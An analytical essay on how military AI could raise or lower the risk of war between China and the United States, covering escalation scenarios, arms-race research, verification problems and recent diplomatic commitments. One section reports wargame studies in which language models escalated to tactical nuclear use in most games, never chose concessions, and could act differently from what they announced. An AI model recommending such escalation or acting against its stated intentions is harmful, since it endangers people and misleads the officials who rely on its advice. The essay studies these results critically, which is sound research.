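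In one possible scenario, a clash has destroyed only machines when a PLA officer on the coast learns that American weapons have shot down a Chinese aircraft. His software recommends firing at an American patrol plane before it flies out of range. If he waits, the two governments will probably spend the next month arguing about the wreckage. If he fires and kills the crew, Washington will consider bombing his missile battery and the radars that guide it. Some of those radars and their communications might also serve China's nuclear forces, so Beijing could mistake the bombing for the start of a disarming strike.

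Financial markets have already had a collapse of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes, though much of the loss was soon reversed. The fall in one major futures market stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Paul Scharre has called the military equivalent a "flash war". If two air forces were fighting, there would be no authority above both of them that could impose a similar pause.

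Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in Perry World House's volume, assumes that wars don't start by accident and thinks there is strong historical evidence for this. In the invented encounter, too, war comes only if the officer fires and leaders then choose to continue. But machines could still leave leaders facing a crisis that nobody wanted, and the risk grows with the number of encounters. If each encounter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to shooting, and there were 500 a year, the chance of at least one shooting that year would be 39 per cent.

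### Fear of falling behind

A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan had enough in storage for perhaps two years, and its leaders attacked Pearl Harbor that December instead of waiting for their navy to run out of fuel. American controls on chip exports have not put China in anything like that position, but they could contribute to the same fear if Chinese leaders came to think that AI would decide the balance of power.

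What the two governments believed would matter more than whether they were right. AI capabilities are hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues note that both governments could enter a crisis expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) sees widening gaps in perception behind much of the two countries' nuclear relationship.

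A preventive attack could target the rival's AI programme. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could threaten to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival control of the world, and so deter each other from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that their intelligence about each other's progress would be unreliable and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

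China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy their work and then put it to better use. There is also a precedent for restraint in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could test a bomb and decided against it. China had no nuclear weapons then, so an attack today would be far more dangerous.

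Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The country that cares more about the outcome can prevail even if its army is weaker. If he is right, falling behind in AI wouldn't leave China or the United States helpless, and neither would need to go to war to keep up.

Taiwan is a more likely target than a data centre in Virginia. If Beijing thought an invasion could succeed in 2027, but expected Taiwan to have enough drones and mines by 2030 to defeat any landing, it might decide to invade early. This porcupine defence should make Taiwan safer in the long run, but it could make the years before it is complete more dangerous. Delivering the weapons quickly would shorten that period.

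### Language models in simulated crises

Several research groups have tested how language models behave in imaginary crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play all sides in conflicts among eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful ones to nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which their developers have long since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

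The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, working in teams, how the United States should respond in a fictional crisis with China, and put the same questions to language models. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models' answers "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario", according to a passage quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). The wargame had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether the models or the experts would be quicker to use them.

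Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time as each other. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents, in which the program replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the model whose action had changed.

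At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

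Deadlines had the most striking effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of them. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it was cautious. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

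The rules encouraged escalation too. The player who acted more aggressively in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model could win with a nuclear attack. In some scenarios, the players were told that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders they played had a high tolerance for risk. Payne had no human players, so we don't know how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

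For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models short questions instead of running long games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. The lowest and highest rates both came from Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE and Zhipu's GLM, which is evidence against a simple split between cautious American AI and aggressive Chinese AI. Gemini recommended actually using nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

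That is far below 95 per cent of games, but part of the gap arises because each game involves many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players 31 choices in total. If each choice carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 45 per cent of games. Differences in the rules, deadlines and models would have to account for the rest.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. They cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

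Simulations like these can show that a model's advice changes with the deadline, the wording or when the same question is asked again, which matters to any headquarters planning to use one. They can't give the probability of a real war, because the models faced no real consequences and no government proposes to let a model make the decision. A model that always recommends escalation is dangerous mainly if tired officials stop questioning its advice, and testing that would require human officials in the simulation.

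### Arms races and wars since 1816

Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, defining an arms race by abnormally fast growth in military spending. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

Wallace's finding was unusually strong for research on war, but other political scientists soon found problems with it. He had divided large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars counted many times over. His index could also register an arms race when only one of the two countries was building up quickly. In 1983 Paul Diehl corrected for both problems and found that only 3 of 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without a mutual build-up.

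Later studies reached conclusions between these two. Susan Sample found that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate before 1945, but not afterwards, when several of those powers had nuclear weapons. Douglas Gibler and colleagues found that countries that were already rivals had more disputes and wars in years with arms races than in years without them. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races and wars both tend to occur in long-running rivalries, and that the connection between them depends on that setting.

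China and the United States are long-running rivals, so the later studies give some cause for concern. Those studies can't establish how much of the danger comes from the weapons, because governments that expect a war also arm for it. All these studies measured military build-ups as a whole. It also isn't clear that the two countries are in an arms race. Sample's result for the years after 1945 is probably the most relevant to two nuclear powers, but that period had very few great-power wars to study.

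### Why AI might make war less likely

Governments have often tolerated the loss of a drone. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off because he had heard they might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. A collision between a Chinese fighter and a crewed American aircraft near Hainan in April 2001 caused a much worse crisis. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days.

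In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with national security professionals, teams that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. But tolerance for drone losses could also make incidents more common, since commanders may send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and the other side may shoot at them more readily. If drones doubled the number of incidents, each would have to be less than half as likely to escalate for the overall danger to fall.

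AI could also improve warning of nuclear attack by reducing false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the odds are 100 to 1 that it is false. Software that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would reduce them to about one every 270 years. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in 1,000 a day, an alarm from the old system would probably be real. Fewer false alarms would help most in such a crisis, because leaders would have good reason to believe an alarm and acting on a false one could be disastrous.

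Nobody has shown that AI can achieve this. The only real nuclear attacks to train it on are the two on Japan in 1945, and an enemy might learn how to deceive it.

Drones may favour defence as well. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves by moving across open ground. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both suffered heavy losses when advancing under drones, and an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would have even less cover. If attacking usually fails, leaders have less reason to start a war and less reason to fear that a rival will. Fearon also thinks that fear of hidden cyberattacks could make commanders less confident that any complicated operation would work.

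He makes an exception for surprise. At the start of a war over Taiwan, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to its missiles. In June 2025, Ukraine showed how effective surprise can be when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it knew who had attacked and could see that most of its nuclear forces were intact. China might be less sure of either in the middle of a war with the United States.

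### Which effect is stronger?

Records of real encounters would help answer the question about drones. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years. If it published similar but separate figures for crewed aircraft and drones, researchers could compare how often each kind of encounter led to damage, and how often damage led to retaliation. Retaliation is rare, so they might need many years of data from several countries.

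Wargames could answer the question about time sooner. Researchers could give teams of American and Chinese officers half an hour each to respond to a reported missile launch, with some of the reports being false. Half the teams would have software that analysed the warning in one minute, while the others would wait ten minutes for a human staff to do it. If the teams with software used the extra nine minutes to check the warning and caught more false alarms, AI would make the decision safer. If they just fired sooner, the Chinese researchers would have good reason to worry about 90-second decisions.

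China's behaviour would show how much it fears for its missiles. Analysts believe it has traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime. If it mounts many more warheads on missiles and keeps more launchers on patrol, it is probably preparing to fire at shorter notice. To attribute this change to AI, analysts would have to rule out American missile defence and ordinary modernisation as the main reasons.

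The United States could test the threat by hunting for its own truck-mounted launchers in an exercise where the crews use decoys and try their best to hide. Finding 90 per cent of them would support Fearon's argument, while finding 99.9 per cent would suggest that China's launchers are very vulnerable. The Pentagon would almost certainly keep either result secret, so Chinese planners would go on preparing for the worse one.

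## Can the two sides restrain each other?

Since 2024, China and the United States have made at least five commitments on military AI or on the crises it could worsen. All are political promises, and none lets either country check what the other is doing.

| Commitment | Wording | Who published it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments | Political statement only |
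| AI dialogue, September 2026 | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | Both governments | Next exchange due in November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel" | Both governments | Not working in mid-November |
| Memorandum on military crises, September 2026 | To conclude it "as soon as possible" | China | Under negotiation |
| Human involvement in major operations, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Neither; an American minister described it on television | No published text |

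President Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, since neither was planning to hand that decision to a machine, but it was the first limit on military AI that the two countries had agreed on. The commitment covers only the decision. Biden's Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima wording leaves out "informing", so a country could automate its whole warning system and still keep the promise. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, discussed nuclear risks together in Shenzhen in November 2026, but agreed only to keep talking, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

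The two governments described the September commitments on AI in almost the same words. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the American one, which differs mainly in using the term "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the incident channel was not yet working and senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

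The military memorandum has also been delayed. Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed to set up channels for defusing incidents when they met in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. A working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing wants to finish the memorandum, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. This time, the delay seems to have come mainly from Washington.

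Bessent has led the AI talks on the American side, while the Pentagon is handling the memorandum. Unless they coordinate closely, an accident involving an AI weapon may be nobody's responsibility.

### The Shenzhen agreement

Bessent described the latest commitment in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that a human must be involved before a "major military operation" begins.

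Only the broader version would apply to the invented clash in the Taiwan Strait, because one drone shooting down another is a military decision but hardly a major operation. Even a full-scale war could satisfy the narrower version if a leader ordered the invasion in person and then let 10,000 drones choose their own targets.

The Chinese account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't mention military operations. The article also reports an agreement between the two sides to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Xinhua could have described the military understanding as an agreement too.

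VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Trump, who had resisted new limits in September, told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

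Xi may have agreed in private to something that Beijing did not want to publish, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement. Either way, an understanding without a text is hard to act on, because officers can't tell what it forbids and neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

### The wider talks

Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a short "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. More than 50 countries, but not China, have endorsed a separate US declaration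 on responsible military AI.

China says it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition is very narrow. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it gave such weapons five basic features:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn by themselves and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

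A drone could be built to search for missile launchers on its own after losing contact with its operator, and to return if it receives a recall signal. It could attack without anyone's approval, yet China could call it acceptable because someone might still be able to stop it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features in the definition, since it might kill their own soldiers and nobody could call it back. A ban based on that definition would therefore restrict the PLA very little.

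The United States doesn't propose even that ban. Its directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, which is a flexible standard, and prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. In practice, both countries remain free to build the same drone.

On 21 November 2026, governments at the Geneva talks agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to prepare a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

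The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The definition will probably be one of the hardest things to agree on. Governments might quickly accept China's version because it would prohibit almost nothing. The Red Cross's much broader definition covers the anti-missile systems that many navies already use, so a treaty based on it would need exceptions from the start.

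### Two identical drones

Even with a clear definition, each country would need a way to check whether the other was complying. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors solved a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. But their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure with a detector.

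Software gives off nothing comparable. Two identical drones on a runway may run the same program, but with one waiting for an operator's approval and the other having that step switched off. An update could change the setting across a whole fleet in minutes.

Limits on military AI are harder to police than limits on missiles because a country can break them faster. A country that exceeds a missile limit has to build more missiles, which usually gives its rival months to notice and respond. But if inspectors proved that every Chinese or American drone needed human approval, either country could still remove that requirement the next day.

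Inspectors could check how a unit operates instead of examining its software. Suppose ten operators supervise 200 drones, and each approval takes 15 seconds. They can approve 40 attacks a minute, so if all 200 drones attacked within a minute during an exercise, most must have acted without approval. European countries already invite foreign observers to some large exercises. But a unit could attack slowly while observers watched and switch to a faster procedure in a war. The observers would also learn how the drones fight, which neither the PLA nor the Pentagon would welcome.

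In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed a way to keep records of attacks that would reveal any tampering. After each attack, the army would save the picture of the target, the operator's approval and the time. A computer would turn this record into a "hash", a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. The army would give its rival the hash immediately and keep the record secret. If a dispute arose later, the army would show its rival the record, and the rival could calculate the hash again to check that nobody had changed the record.

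This could work well with sampling. If 2 per cent of attacks had no human approval, an inspector who opened 100 records at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. But a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since the army made it. An army could forge the approval at the time of the attack or leave some attacks out of the log. Even a genuine record would show that somebody pressed a button, but not whether they had examined the target. And in a war, neither side would open its targeting files to the enemy.

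Governments could also limit how many drones they have or what those drones may do. They can use satellites to count large jets and undersea drones, but not small quadcopters in a warehouse. A limit on numbers would also treat remotely piloted and autonomous drones alike.

Rules about where drones may go are much easier to check. If the two countries agreed that armed drones must stay 10 kilometres from each other's crewed aircraft, radar could detect a violation whether a person or software was steering the drone. Such a rule could prevent some of the encounters that might start a war, though it would not stop autonomous attacks once a war had begun.

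Hotlines help only after something has gone wrong. The invented clash in the Taiwan Strait was over in less than 30 seconds, so a call could not have prevented the first shots, though it might have stopped the officer on the coast from firing at a crewed plane afterwards. There is a real precedent from June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty during the Six-Day War. American carriers launched aircraft to help the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain where they were going, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

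A hotline works only if the other side answers. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing has withheld military contact to show anger, so a hotline is least dependable in a crisis.

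### Two agreements from 1972

Some agreements have worked without inspectors. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet ships on successive days. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other. It also required pilots to take similar care around ships, and naval officers to meet every year to go through complaints.

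Serious incidents became rarer. The agreement held up reasonably well even in October 1973, when large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during a war between their allies. But the agreement did not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

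The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature six weeks before the naval agreement, also had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

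The naval agreement and the biological treaty differed in how easily each side could see a violation and in who suffered from it. A captain who aimed his guns at an American destroyer did so in full view of its crew, and risked the same treatment the next day. A secret laboratory couldn't be seen from outside and seemed to offer a military advantage. A rule about distance or radar is closer to the naval agreement, while a promise that a human will approve each attack is closer to the biological treaty, because a rival can't see it being broken and the army that breaks it may gain speed.

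This suggests starting with rules for how drones behave near each other. In the hypothetical clash, a ban on pointing targeting radar at nearby aircraft would have stopped the chain of events after two seconds. Aircraft carry receivers that detect such radar, so each side would know if the other had broken the rule. Drones might follow it more reliably than pilots, who sometimes show off or lose their temper.

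China and the United States already have a forum and a set of rules to build on. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, and their officers met under it in Honolulu in November 2025 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025). They added rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015, but risky intercepts continued.

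One reason China is wary of rules for military encounters is that it objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and rules that made those flights safer would also make them easier. The Soviet navy, by contrast, operated around the world and wanted protection for its own ships. As China sends more ships and aircraft far from home, it may come to want the same protection.

### Is a weak agreement better than none?

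Sceptics think China would sign such promises and carry on as before. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, found that strategic competition had not changed and predicted that future talks would test commitments without resolving the core conflicts. Some Chinese scholars are just as doubtful about Washington. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that "we need not harbour excessive illusions" about summits, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

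An unverified promise may also bind the two countries unequally. If the Pentagon ignored it, an auditor, a senator or a journalist might find out, but the PLA faces no such scrutiny. In the drone example from the start, a state scores 0 if it holds back and its rival doesn't. An agreement that made Washington more trusting without changing the PLA's behavior would make that result more likely for the United States.

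Supporters of talks need to assume only that China has interests of its own, not that it is trustworthy. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes Beijing's worry about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Chinese officials feared that American companies could develop cyber tools like this, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to agree on rules about misuse, escalation and crisis communication. Her argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for drone swarms, because the PLA hopes to gain an advantage from swarms.

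Contact between officials may help even if the documents are vague. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank where Victor Gao is vice-president, told CBS News that working-level and military talks could make stability depend less on the two presidents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both sides could work through such scenarios together without revealing any code.

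How much a weak agreement helps depends on how likely each side already thought the other was to show restraint. In the drone example, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An agreement that raised this estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would change the state's decision, but one that raised it from 10 to 20 per cent would not. Many supporters of an American lead put the chance of Chinese restraint at roughly 10 to 20 per cent or lower.

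### Signs that the promises matter

The next dispute over Taiwan will be a good test of the hotlines. Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, so keeping its military and AI channels open after another American arms sale or official visit would be a change. Routine tests would provide evidence sooner. Operators of the Moscow hotline exchanged test messages every hour so that they would quickly know if the line had failed.

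The Pentagon could resume publishing the number of risky intercepts to show whether a memorandum had changed how pilots and drones behave. It would need to report them per 100 patrols, because the total could also fall if the United States flew fewer patrols. China could publish its own figures for American aircraft and ships that came too close to its forces.

Purchasing records may be better evidence than speeches of whether the two sides are keeping humans in control. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, the PLA and the Pentagon should start paying for drones that wait for approval when they lose contact, and for logs that record who gave it. Both features cost money and could slow an army down in a war. The sceptics would have good evidence if China issued tenders for swarms that keep attacking under jamming, or if the Pentagon dropped the requirement for human judgement from its revised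 directive.
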